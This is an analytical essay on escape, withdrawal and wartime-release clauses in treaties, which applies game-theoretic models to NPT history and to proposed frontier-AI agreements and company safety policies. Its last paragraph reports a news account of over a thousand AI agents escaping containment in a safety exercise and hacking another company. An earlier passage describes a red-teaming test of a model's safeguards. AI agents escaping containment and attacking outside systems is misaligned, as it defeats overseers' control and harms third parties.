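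The deterrent can fail because the temptation to break the agreement varies. A flood of imports or a change in domestic politics may suddenly make protection worth much more to a government, and neither side can foresee when. Under a strict agreement, a single bad year can end cooperation for good. An escape clause lets the government raise its barriers openly for that year, accept a penalty and go back to complying. The other government tolerates this because it may need to do the same later. Rosendorff and Milner prove that, with a suitable penalty, both governments do at least as well as they would without the clause.

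Governments will use an escape clause all the time if it is too easy to invoke, so the agreement hardly restrains them, but they will break the agreement instead if escaping is too hard. American trade law suggests that difficulty affects use. Under its main escape clause, which requires an official finding that imports have injured or threatened an industry, only 92 cases began between 1975 and 1990, and 13 industries won relief. Governments around the world invoked antidumping rules, which are usually easier to use, more than 2,000 times between 1970 and 2001. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different countries and years.

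George Downs and David Rocke had reached a more pessimistic result in 1995. In their model, as Rosendorff and Milner summarise it, a government that cheats faces retaliation for a limited number of periods. Because domestic politics are uncertain, any government might have to cheat one day, so governments agree on short punishments, which support only modest cooperation. An escape clause can avoid this problem, because a government that admits to an emergency and accepts a penalty for using the clause need not face retaliation.

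Most treaties have no escape clause. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) examined a random sample of 234 agreements and found escape clauses in 19 per cent and withdrawal clauses in 70 per cent. Only 13 had no escape clause, withdrawal clause or time limit. States evidently want a way out, but they provide for withdrawal more often than for temporary release.

### Do wary states join?

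An escape clause should make a treaty easier to sign, because a government risks less by signing. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book, points out that uncertainty about the future can keep states from making an agreement that would benefit them. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, expects more states to join a treaty if they have a right to leave it, for the same reason.

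The NPT's history gives this some support. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that several American allies worried about how long the treaty would bind them. The United States wanted it to last indefinitely, but Italy and West Germany wanted a time limit, and the United States conceded a limit of 25 years. West German officials feared that the NPT might outlast the North Atlantic Treaty, leaving them without American protection or the means to replace it. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, objected even to 25 years because he could not know how the situation in his region would develop.

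Australia also provides some evidence that the American interpretations of the treaty won over a country outside NATO. In April 1968 American officials learned that staff at Australia's atomic energy commission would not consider signing without an interpretation that allowed an ally to deploy nuclear weapons. But the United States held that such deployment was lawful even in peacetime, and the documents don't show that anyone in Canberra cared whether the treaty lapsed in war. Australia signed in 1970 and ratified in 1973, after a change of government.

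A right to leave the treaty in an emergency did not solve India's problem. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told a Canadian diplomat in 1967 that with China behind her and Pakistan nearby, she saw no alternative to keeping open the option of making nuclear weapons. Leaving the treaty would have removed the legal obstacle to building a bomb, but a country that had stayed away from the technology would still have needed years to build one. Escape clauses are probably most attractive to governments that think the danger is remote, or that have an ally with the weapon ready.

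### Deeper limits and an orderly return

Governments may accept stricter limits in normal times if they know they can escape them in a crisis. Helfer makes this argument, as do Rosendorff and Milner. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the depth of cooperation affects how likely a state is to leave, so governments do best to start with less ambitious commitments when exit is possible.

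The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a government in Rosendorff and Milner's model returns to the treaty after each escape, whereas in the 2018 model it reneges. A wartime release resembles both, because the drafters usually intend a return that may never happen. But the 2018 model's reason for caution applies less strongly to a clause that only war can trigger, since the risk of war depends on much besides the strictness of an arms treaty. The naval treaties are weak evidence either way. The limits of 1936 were weaker than those of 1922, but Japan's absence explains this better than the escape clauses do.

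Supporters also argue that a state can return to a treaty more easily if it left lawfully than if it violated the treaty. Helfer counted 1,547 notices of withdrawal from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded in that period, 191 had lost at least one member through withdrawal. States have left treaties more often than lawyers had assumed, about once every ten days since 1975, but a right to leave has not caused most treaties to lose their members.

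These figures cannot show what effect the exit clauses had. Helfer excluded treaties without such a clause, so there is no comparison group, and the data rarely include a state's reason for leaving. Many departures were administrative, as when a government left an obsolete convention after joining its replacement.

Some of the states he describes later returned. The Soviet Union and several of its allies walked out of the World Health Organization around 1950 and came back within a few years. The organisation's rules did not provide for leaving, so the other members treated the absence as a pause in participation. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002. None of these states had to give up weapons to return, whereas a state released by war might have to, and the naval powers released in 1939 never returned.

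A state can be penalized even for a lawful exit. Using data on all treaties registered with the UN, Averell Schmidt found that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. This reduction may act as the penalty that Rosendorff and Milner's argument requires, although a state fighting for its survival is unlikely to give it much weight.

### How war differs from a bad year

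The trade argument depends on a penalty for using the escape clause, and a wartime release normally has none. At most, the government has to notify its partners. A war between great powers is itself a penalty, since nobody would start one merely to escape a limit on weapons. But a government that is fighting a small war anyway would face little further penalty for escaping under a trigger as broad as "armed conflict".

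A trading partner tolerates a temporary tariff because it expects to want one itself and because the agreement will be back in force next year, but an enemy in wartime has neither reason. A wartime release also frees both sides at once, and under the naval treaties it could free neutrals too. Rosendorff and Milner write that their result holds if political shocks hit both countries together, but they have in mind something like a jump in the price of an imported material. They do not consider an attack by one country on the other.

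The part of the argument that still holds is that an escape clause lets a government stop complying openly if it would have stopped in a war whatever the treaty said. Afterwards, the parties can try to revive the treaty without first settling who broke it. Finke makes the related point that states are more likely to violate agreements to limit AI if those agreements leave them too little sovereignty.

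### "Nuclear pregnancy"

The case against a release starts with the preparations a state can make while still complying. On 10 June 1968, two days before the UN General Assembly endorsed the NPT, Henry Owen, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff, sent Dean Rusk a study by the political scientist Richard Rosecrance. According to the National Security Archive, Rosecrance warned that countries could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" by developing their peaceful programmes until they could assemble and detonate a bomb "in short order". They could then withdraw from the treaty and do so.

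According to Rosecrance, a party could stockpile bomb material, experiment with fast reactors, develop nuclear engines for warships, and use conventional explosives to practise implosion, the technique of squeezing a bomb's core. He thought the United States had little leverage to stop any of this. The best it could do, in his view, was keep its forces and political influence abroad so that vulnerable countries would not feel a need for the bomb. If it pulled back, he expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly, possibly to Japan and Australia.

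This is hedging, which means preparing in peacetime to shorten breakout time, the time a state needs to get the forbidden weapon once it stops complying. Rosecrance was writing about ordinary withdrawal, but a release in war makes the problem worse. Suppose a state has a breakout time of six months. If it must give three months' notice and comply until the notice expires, its rivals have nine months of warning. If war releases it at once, they have six months. If hedging has also cut its breakout time to one month, they have one month.

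According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), a right to leave a treaty insures a state against bad surprises, while a long notice period protects that state from others leaving suddenly to exploit it. The paper credits this theory partly to Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Finke puts a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so the NPT's three months is on the short side. But a release that takes effect on the first day of a war removes this protection, however long the notice period is.

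No state has yet hedged in the way Rosecrance feared, by complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty until it was nearly ready to build a bomb, then withdrawing and building one. American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to acquire nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive counts five that have developed them since the treaty's signing. Of these, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, South Africa joined only after dismantling its bombs, and North Korea was already violating the treaty when it left.

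That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that hedging is rare. A state can stop just short of a weapon and benefit from being known to be close. Ford notes that Iran, Turkey and Saudi Arabia have all threatened to leave the NPT, and he accuses Iran of using the threat to extract concessions. The threat would carry little weight if a country had no nuclear programme it could turn to making weapons. NATO's nuclear sharing also prepared allies for release in war, although their trained crews were of no use without an American warhead.

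Some governments have tried to reduce the benefits of hedging. Ford reports that in 2008 the United States and South Korea called for any state that left the NPT to eliminate the nuclear items it had acquired as a party or return them to the supplier. Germany wanted to restrict such items permanently to peaceful purposes. Neither proposal became binding. Even a binding rule would be difficult to enforce against a state released by war, because inspectors would have to enter a country under attack to check compliance.

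### The fear of a head start

Hedging becomes more dangerous when each side watches the other do it. The economist Thomas Schelling considered this problem in the 1960s, when governments were discussing general disarmament. States that had given up their weapons would still know how to make them, so a crisis could set off a race to rearm. If the first to finish could win the war or dictate terms, each government would want to start before the other did. Schelling concluded that disarmament would be safer if a small lead in rearming gave little advantage.

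In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model how this fear can lead to war. One state may secretly invest in arms, and the other can tolerate this, arm in response, attack, or offer a deal. If the investment succeeds, the second state will have to make larger concessions in every later dispute. It may therefore prefer to act early, to prevent that shift in power and avoid the cost of a long competition.

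A deal can prevent this if the first state has more to lose by cheating than to gain. Suppose its secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, which everyone would then notice, and the other state has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded. The cheater then loses the benefits of the deal with a probability of

0.1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.55.

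If those benefits are large enough, a 55 per cent chance of losing them is a sufficient deterrent. Closer monitoring raises the chance of detection, but Coe and Vaynman argue that it also reveals where the monitored state is weak, which is why so few arms control deals succeed. They think Iraq obstructed inspectors in the years before 2003 because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. As a result, the inspections could not reassure the rest of the world, which contributed to the American invasion.

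Coe and Vaynman do not discuss wartime releases, but their reasoning applies to them. A state that cheats on a deal gives up future benefits only if the deal would otherwise have lasted. Once war looks likely and both sides know it will end the deal, each has less to lose by cheating and knows the same is true of the other. Each then has more reason to suspect the other of cheating during a crisis, when suspicion is dangerous, so the release could itself help bring on a war.

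There is no clear historical example of a wartime release hastening a war. The naval treaties had such releases, and no historian cited so far blames one of them for this. A head start in battleships gave little advantage, because they were slow to build and hard to hide. Coe and Vaynman point out that governments could count such ships through ordinary espionage, without inspectors. The danger should be greater for a weapon that a state can prepare legally and finish quickly in secret.

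### A worked example

A small repeated game shows how large these effects might be. Two states have promised not to build a weapon. In each period, each receives 3 if both comply and 1 if both race to build it. A state that cheats while the other complies receives 5 in that period, after which the other finds out and they race for ever. Each state discounts future payoffs by a factor of d per period, so if d is 0.9, a payoff next period counts for 90 per cent of the same payoff now.

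A state that always complies receives 3/(1 − d) in total. One that cheats receives 5 now and 1 in every later period, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good if

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Putting these payoffs into Rosendorff and Milner's general condition for an agreement without an escape clause gives the same threshold. When d is 0.9, both states comply comfortably.

Now suppose that war breaks out with probability w before each new period, that it ends the treaty, and that what the states receive afterwards does not depend on how they behaved before. The future of the treaty then counts only if peace lasts, so the condition becomes

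d(1 − w) ≥ 0.5.

If w is 2 per cent, the left side is 0.88 and compliance holds. If w is 50 per cent, the left side is 0.45 and compliance fails before any war begins, because the states expect too little further peacetime to make compliance worthwhile. Compliance fails once w exceeds about 44 per cent.

It would be wrong to blame all of this on the clause, because a war might have destroyed the treaty anyway. Suppose that without a release the treaty would survive a war half the time. At a w of 50 per cent, it then ends with a probability of only 25 per cent per period, and the left side is

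0.9 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.675,

so the states comply. Here the release makes the difference between compliance and cheating. But if no treaty could have survived the war, the figure would be 0.45 with or without the clause. In this model a release costs only as much as the treaty's chance of surviving war.

One argument for a narrow trigger is that it loses less compliance. A treaty between nuclear powers would probably not survive a general war between them, so a clause that applied only in that case would lose very little. The same treaty could easily survive a border clash or a war against a third country, and a clause that ended it then would lose years of compliance.

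A period here is the time a state can cheat before the others find out and respond, so how extreme a 50 per cent chance of war per period is depends on how long that takes. If it takes a year, the example requires an even chance of war within the year. If it takes a month, the same yearly risk is about 5.6 per cent per month, and the left side of the condition rises from 0.45 to about 0.94. Quick detection therefore protects a treaty against the prospect of release as well as against ordinary cheating.

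### Adding a head start

So far cheating has brought no advantage in the war itself. Suppose instead that a state which has cheated for one period gets a head start worth h if war comes in the next. Cheating now gains 2 at once and dwh on average from the head start. It loses 2 in every later period of peace. Writing b for d(1 − w), compliance holds if

2b/(1 − b) ≥ 2 + dwh.

The table shows the largest head start that compliance can withstand when d is 0.9.

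| Chance of war per period (w) | b | Largest tolerable head start (h) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.88 | about 720 |
| 10% | 0.81 | about 73 |
| 20% | 0.72 | about 17.5 |
| 30% | 0.63 | about 5.2 |
| 40% | 0.54 | about 1 |
| 50% | 0.45 | none |

The tolerable head start shrinks fast as the risk of war rises, because the lead is more likely to be useful and the state can expect a shorter peace. At a 20 per cent risk, a state would comply even if cheating promised a wartime advantage worth almost nine times the per-period difference between compliance and racing. At 40 per cent, an advantage worth half the per-period difference is enough to make it cheat.

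A state that secretly built a weapon has a head start in war with or without a release clause. It may keep that advantage longer if its victim remains bound and obeys, whereas a release lets the victim start catching up lawfully. The clause still makes cheating more tempting overall, because it removes any chance that the treaty would outlast the war. If the treaty had an even chance of surviving the war, the tolerable head start at a w of 40 per cent would be about 8.7 instead of 1.

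Lawful hedging is harder to deter than cheating because the other side cannot treat it as a breach. Suppose hedging lowers a state's payoff by 1 per period and gives the same head start as cheating. A state will then hedge whenever dwh is more than 1. When w is 20 per cent, states hedge if h is above about 5.6, but they comply with the treaty's ban up to an h of 17.5. Between those values, both states obey the treaty while preparing to leave it. If they prepare equally, neither gains a lead and each loses 1 per period. A release encourages these preparations because it makes them lawful to use on the first day of the war.

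Helfer describes a milder version of this, in which states that fear their partners may leave a treaty invest less in making it work. Under an arms treaty, such a state might keep a production line or a team of weapon designers that it would have given up if the treaty were more durable.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the risk of war is the same in every period, which makes treaties look more fragile than they are. Most crises pass, and a government that expects this still has a long period of compliance to protect. If the risk is high in this period but will fall back to 2 per cent if peace holds, a state with no head start to gain will comply until the immediate chance of war reaches about 87 per cent. With a head start worth 10, it will comply until that chance reaches about 55 per cent.

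The model also assumes that the risk of war is outside the two states' control, but their preparations may raise it, as in Coe and Vaynman's model, or lower it by making an attack look less promising. It further assumes that the states are identical and that cheating is always discovered after one period. It includes no allies or neutrals, so a release cannot spread from the states at war to others.

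The example's most important omission favours critics of release clauses. It assumes that both states have already signed, so it includes the harm a release might do but not the benefit of bringing in a wary state. If a state would refuse to join without the clause, the alternative is racing from the start, with a payoff of 1 per period instead of 3. A treaty would then be worth having even if it might collapse in a severe crisis. West Germany may have been a state that needed a release clause to join in 1967, but India was not, because no escape clause on offer would have satisfied it.

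### The opposite distortion

A treaty that still binds its parties in war, such as the landmine ban, avoids the problem of release, but it gives a government that fears an attack a reason to withdraw while it still can.

In the same game, suppose that a state still bound by the treaty when war comes obeys it, and suffers an extra loss L because it may not use the weapon. Staying in the treaty for another period gains the state 2 over racing, but carries an expected loss of dwL. It will leave once dwL is greater than 2. If L is 20 and d is 0.9, that happens when w, the chance of war, passes about 11 per cent per period. A release would remove this reason to leave, and without a head start to gain, the state would not cheat until the chance of war passed 44 per cent.

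Leaving early is less harmful than secret cheating in one respect, because other states can see it and respond during the notice period. In a tense year, however, a rival may read the notice as preparation for war. One withdrawal may also prompt others, since each state that leaves makes membership less valuable to the rest. States are even more tempted to leave when their likely enemy never joined, as Russia never joined the landmine ban, because the treaty then gives them no protection against the country they fear.

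Preventing states from leaving during a war works better for treaties about conduct in war than for bans on weapons. Helfer points to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect prisoners, the wounded and civilians. A party may leave on a year's notice, but if it gives notice during a conflict, it remains bound until peace is concluded and the people the conventions protect have gone home. Few governments have reason to leave such a treaty early, because its rules also protect their own soldiers when the enemy captures them. A government at war gains much less from a ban on possessing a weapon, especially if it suspects that the enemy has already built one.

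## Which conditional clauses do AI proposals and rules already contain?

None of the main proposals for limiting frontier AI would release its parties if war broke out. They do set conditions for leaving the agreement, loosening its limits and using force against states that exceed them, and these conditions would largely determine how a war affected the agreement. AI rules that governments have already adopted address defence more directly, usually by exempting it.

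### MIRI's limits and who can change them

The most complete text is the draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025. It would limit the training of a new model to 10^24 FLOP. For models that predate the agreement, it would limit post-training, which means further training of a finished model, to 10^23 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the higher limit by mid-2025, and developers have published many of them openly, so nobody could stop people from using those. The lower limit would at least stop anyone from changing them much.

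An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would coordinate inspections and propose threshold changes, which either Council member could veto. The head of the technical body could also change a threshold immediately if "inaction poses a security risk", but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

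MIRI presumably meant for thresholds to be tightened, for example after a discovery that made training much cheaper, but the wording would also allow them to be raised. This is the closest the draft comes to a suspension clause. It would help little in a war between the two Council members, because each could veto a change that helped the other.

The technical body could also authorise exceptions, even above the main ceiling, for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe. Military work is not on the list, and the armed forces have no exemption. At most, they could expect lighter inspection, with more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners at sensitive sites. MIRI concedes in its commentary that militaries may not want any monitoring of their data centres, and that treating some sites differently might look unfair.

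### What would happen to the draft in a war

None of the draft's fifteen articles contains the word "war". They mainly restrict training and research, so an army could keep using the models it already had but would have trouble changing them.

Suppose the United States and China are at war, and the American military wants to adapt an existing model to a new task with 5 × 10^22 FLOP of further training. That amount is below the post-training ceiling but large enough to need approval from both countries' inspectors, and the Chinese inspector would be very unlikely to give it.

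The position would be worse if the inspectors had left, because Article VII requires owners to switch off their AI chips whenever the technical body cannot verify what the chips are doing. The verification methods it lists include hardware that would let the Council disable chips remotely "if compliance cannot be verified". The Council would need consensus to do so, which offers some protection, but only to its members.

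The draft has one useful emergency provision. A state must normally announce a transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval, but it may report emergency transfers "undertaken for safety or security reasons" as soon as practicable. A country under bombardment could therefore move its chips out of range, though it could not train anything new on them.

The draft does not mention war, so its limits would therefore still bind the parties during one, and the loss of inspectors could stop even permitted work. A victim of aggression might still suspend the agreement under the general law of self-defence, but that process is slow and open to dispute.

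MIRI does address hostile conduct in a suggested first stage, before any limits on training. The United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. This promise is implicitly conditional, much like the Geneva Protocol with its reservations, because it stops binding a state once its enemy has attacked first.

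### Article XV: how a state would leave

Article XV of the draft copies the extraordinary-events clause of the nuclear treaties. A war over Taiwan would be more clearly related to the agreement's subject than most wars, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. But a party must give twelve months' notice before withdrawing, four times as long as the NPT requires.

During those twelve months, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send every cluster larger than 16 H100s out of its territory to a place the Council approves, or make it permanently inoperable. The same applies to its advanced chip-making equipment.

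A state that followed this procedure would lose its chips and the means of making more, whereas members may keep their chips in monitored facilities and run existing models on them. Article XV therefore allows formal withdrawal but doesn't release a state from the limits in practice. A great power losing a war is very unlikely to ship its data centres abroad, especially if its enemy sits on the Council that must approve the destination.

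MIRI acknowledges that these duties go beyond any it could readily find in earlier treaties, although American and South Korean officials proposed something similar in 2008 for states leaving the NPT. MIRI proposes them because it thinks superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. On that view, a right to leave and build it would defeat the agreement, and one departure might start a race.

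MIRI also considered stronger barriers to withdrawal. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently shut the clusters down, or make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They could also keep important hardware in third countries, which could seize it if its owner withdrew. The draft's withdrawal article includes none of these.

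When a reader questioned the withdrawal terms online, one author replied that states would negotiate them heavily and admitted having little confidence in the details. The author expected few states to want to leave, because outsiders would either get no AI chips or risk having members disrupt their projects. This argument is stronger for small countries than for the United States or China. If either left, the remaining members would be much less able to deny it anything, and China already has its own chip industry.

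MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes the process in milder terms. It mentions a duty to cooperate and steps to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, but it does not mention removing or destroying that state's chips.

### Article XII: force against a state that builds

A state that left would also remain exposed to what the draft calls protective actions. Article XII allows a party to act against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that the target is violating the main limits to build superintelligence, or is about to. A separate definition makes that intent easier to establish, because anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be aiming at superintelligence.

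Except in an emergency, the party must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, it may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy hardware by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the party may not use it to take territory or change a government. The party must also publish a statement identifying its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

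The other parties promise not to treat such an attack as aggression and not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, the American or Chinese government could apparently block a finding against itself. The draft also has a faster procedure for settling suspicions, in which a party accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. MIRI hopes this is quick enough to persuade others to wait before attacking.

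The legal basis for Article XII is doubtful. It relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Parties could agree not to complain about strikes on one another, but they could not consent on behalf of a country that never joined. The Charter also prevails over other treaties where they conflict. MIRI cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents. These show that states will use force to stop a weapons programme, but they don't establish a legal right to do so.

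MIRI wrote this article out in full because it thinks the threat of force is central to making the agreement work, and that states are less likely to misjudge a threat if its terms are clear. The article would complicate any wartime release, since a protective action could itself start the war that triggers the release.

### The earlier draft had a larger council

Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its articles on withdrawal and protective action are almost the same, but it gives the two leading powers much less control. An International Superintelligence Agency would run the treaty. The agency's council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and most decisions would need only a majority.

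| | Draft published with the book | Draft of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members | The United States and China at first |
| Approving a short-notice inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Approving an exception to the training limits | Two-thirds majority | The technical body, unless a Council member vetoes |
| Approving a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The agency; no reply within 30 days counts as approval | An American and a Chinese inspector, in writing |
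| Amending the main text | No party may object | Consensus of the Council |

Under the earlier version, the council would have fifteen members and vote by majority, so it could keep working while two of its members fought each other, and it could order an inspection that one of them opposed. Under the November version, war between the United States and China would paralyse the Council, because neither inspections nor amendments could go ahead without both. But the earlier version would be harder for either power to accept, since thirteen other governments could outvote them.

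The November draft also added the remote switch-off and a power to limit AI chip production. The production limit is meant to prevent states from hedging by stockpiling chips for use after they withdraw. The NPT has no similar provision.

### Finke's conditions for loosening the limits

MIRI intends the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. It suggests signs of this, such as a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. But these suggestions are in the accompanying report, and no article of the agreement ties the thresholds to them. Finke tries to fill this gap in a July 2026 paper, where he examines seven ways to decide when an agreement should loosen or end and judges each by four standards.

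*Accuracy* means the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. *Verifiability* means everyone can tell whether the condition has been met. *Sovereignty* is the freedom a state keeps to change its mind, and *precedent* is the record of similar clauses in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

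| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for loosening | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal in extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No incidents of harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
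| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own judgments and are not entirely consistent. For example, he rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his summary of the grades. His reasons are still informative. A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but developers who expect the agreement to expire can spend its last years preparing to race. An absence of incidents is easy to measure, but anyone who wants to keep the limits in place could cause an incident, and a quiet period under restrictions is poor evidence of what would happen without them. If the limits depended on creating a global project, a state whose participation was essential could keep them in force by refusing to join.

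Preparedness, the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to absorb AI's effects. It is hard to state how much preparedness is enough. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the model's developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A relaxation condition based on the first result would have been met too early.

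He therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply from the start, and the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising them. The conditions would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

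Under this arrangement, a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to expire, without giving the justification that withdrawal would require. The fixed term therefore brings back some of the problem that led Finke to give time limits a low grade for accuracy.

### Finke on withdrawal

Finke would also let a party withdraw in extraordinary events on four months' notice, a third of the period in MIRI's draft. He derives the figure from how fast a country outside the agreement could build a large data centre. He is concerned that such a country could catch up with the members while they are still bound. He doesn't consider war between members, although his survey mentions the nuclear ban treaty's rule for states at war.

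If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. He bases this on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and on the disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. The naval treaty is an odd example, because it gave parties more ways out than he proposes for AI. They could suspend most of their duties in a war, and they could end the treaty on two years' notice. Finke describes the notice provision but not the war article.

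Finke's recommendation also assumes that outsiders are the main reason to leave. Even if an agreement included every country able to build frontier AI, its members might still fight one another, and without a withdrawal clause they would have to rely on the general law of treaties. Finke suggests that a country without such a clause might invoke a fundamental change of circumstances if an outsider unexpectedly caught up. But if negotiators had left out the clause because they thought no outsider could catch up, they would clearly have considered the possibility, so the change would hardly count as unforeseen.

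### A pause that begins when a model looks too dangerous

MIRI and Finke would both impose limits immediately and relax them later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) instead proposes letting development continue, but requiring parties to pause work on a particular model if government AI safety institutes find its risks unacceptable.

The idea comes from what Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others called "if-then commitments", which take effect only when an AI system shows a specified dangerous capability. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* adapted it for states. There, the parties would halt potentially unsafe training once they came "too close to loss of control". This trigger was vague, and someone would have to decide when it had been met. The Observatory's later *New AI safety treaty paper out*, which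 introduced the 2025 paper, gave that role to the institutes, which would consider loss of control as one of several risks.

Only the pause is conditional. From the outset, developers of models above a compute threshold would have to submit to tests of those models and audits of their security and management. Companies that rent out computing power would report how much their customers used. The institutes would set and revise the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues do not specify a number, but the thresholds for regulation in the proposals they review range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

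The trigger depends on tests that are still unreliable. Small changes in how testers word their questions can change the results, and the UK's institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. It therefore matters a lot who bears the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, whom the paper cites, wants tests convincing enough that a bad result would justify a pause. One example is a trial of whether novices could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to prove that their models are safe. Scholefield and colleagues lean towards Miotti and Wasil, since under the treaty Scholefield's group proposes, the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable.

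The institutes are also national bodies. According to the paper, an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, so other parties would have to accept its results. That may work between friendly governments. In a war, an American or Chinese institute would decide whether its own country's most advanced model was too dangerous to continue, and the enemy would have little reason to believe a favourable answer.

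The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and its listed provisions include no wartime exception or withdrawal clause. A state at war could keep training as long as its institute didn't object, so it would need a release less than it would under MIRI's ceiling. But the institute would face heavy pressure not to object.

### Exclusions and waivers for defence

Existing rules on AI mostly avoid the problem of war by not covering the armed forces. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence". Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, provided these respect international law and democratic institutions. The European Union's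 AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Like the NPT's treatment of fuel for submarine reactors, this kind of exclusion leaves military use outside the rules, so the armed forces need no escape clause in war. That makes sense for rules about discrimination or consumer safety, but it would defeat a ceiling on training compute. A government could train a forbidden model in a military data centre that the other parties would have no right to inspect.

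The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons is closer to a wartime escape clause. The January 2023 version requires senior officials to approve certain weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, both before formal development and again before the military fields them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive this requirement in cases of "urgent military need", but the weapon must still undergo legal review.

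The waiver is narrow in that it lifts a procedure but keeps the most basic legal check. Few arms treaties have attempted this kind of partial release. But its trigger is broad, because it requires neither a war nor an attack, and a single official of the government that wants the weapon decides whether it has been met. That is tolerable in an internal rule, which the department could rewrite anyway, but other countries would have no reason to accept it in a treaty.

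### If a rival releases a dangerous model

AI companies have promised in their safety policies not to develop or release certain models without adequate safeguards, and some have reserved the right to do less if a competitor does. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

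Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar provision. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would add little to the risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and make the case for regulation to the US government.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, came closer to providing for war. Under it, the company might loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would do this only in consultation with governments. It has revised the policy several times since.

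These clauses resemble the escalator clauses of the naval treaties because an outsider's conduct triggers them, and the party that wants more freedom decides whether that has happened. The 1930 treaty at least required a government to state the tonnage it wanted, whereas OpenAI's clause limits adjustments according to their effect on overall risk, which the company assesses itself.

Such clauses could also trigger one another. If several companies have them, a single careless release could lead each company to lower its safeguards, and each could cite the others as evidence that the risks had changed. Anthropic's argument that it would add little to the risk is reasonable for one company, but becomes less reasonable as more companies use it.

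### Two American bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligent AI, temporarily pause other advanced AI development and direct the government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

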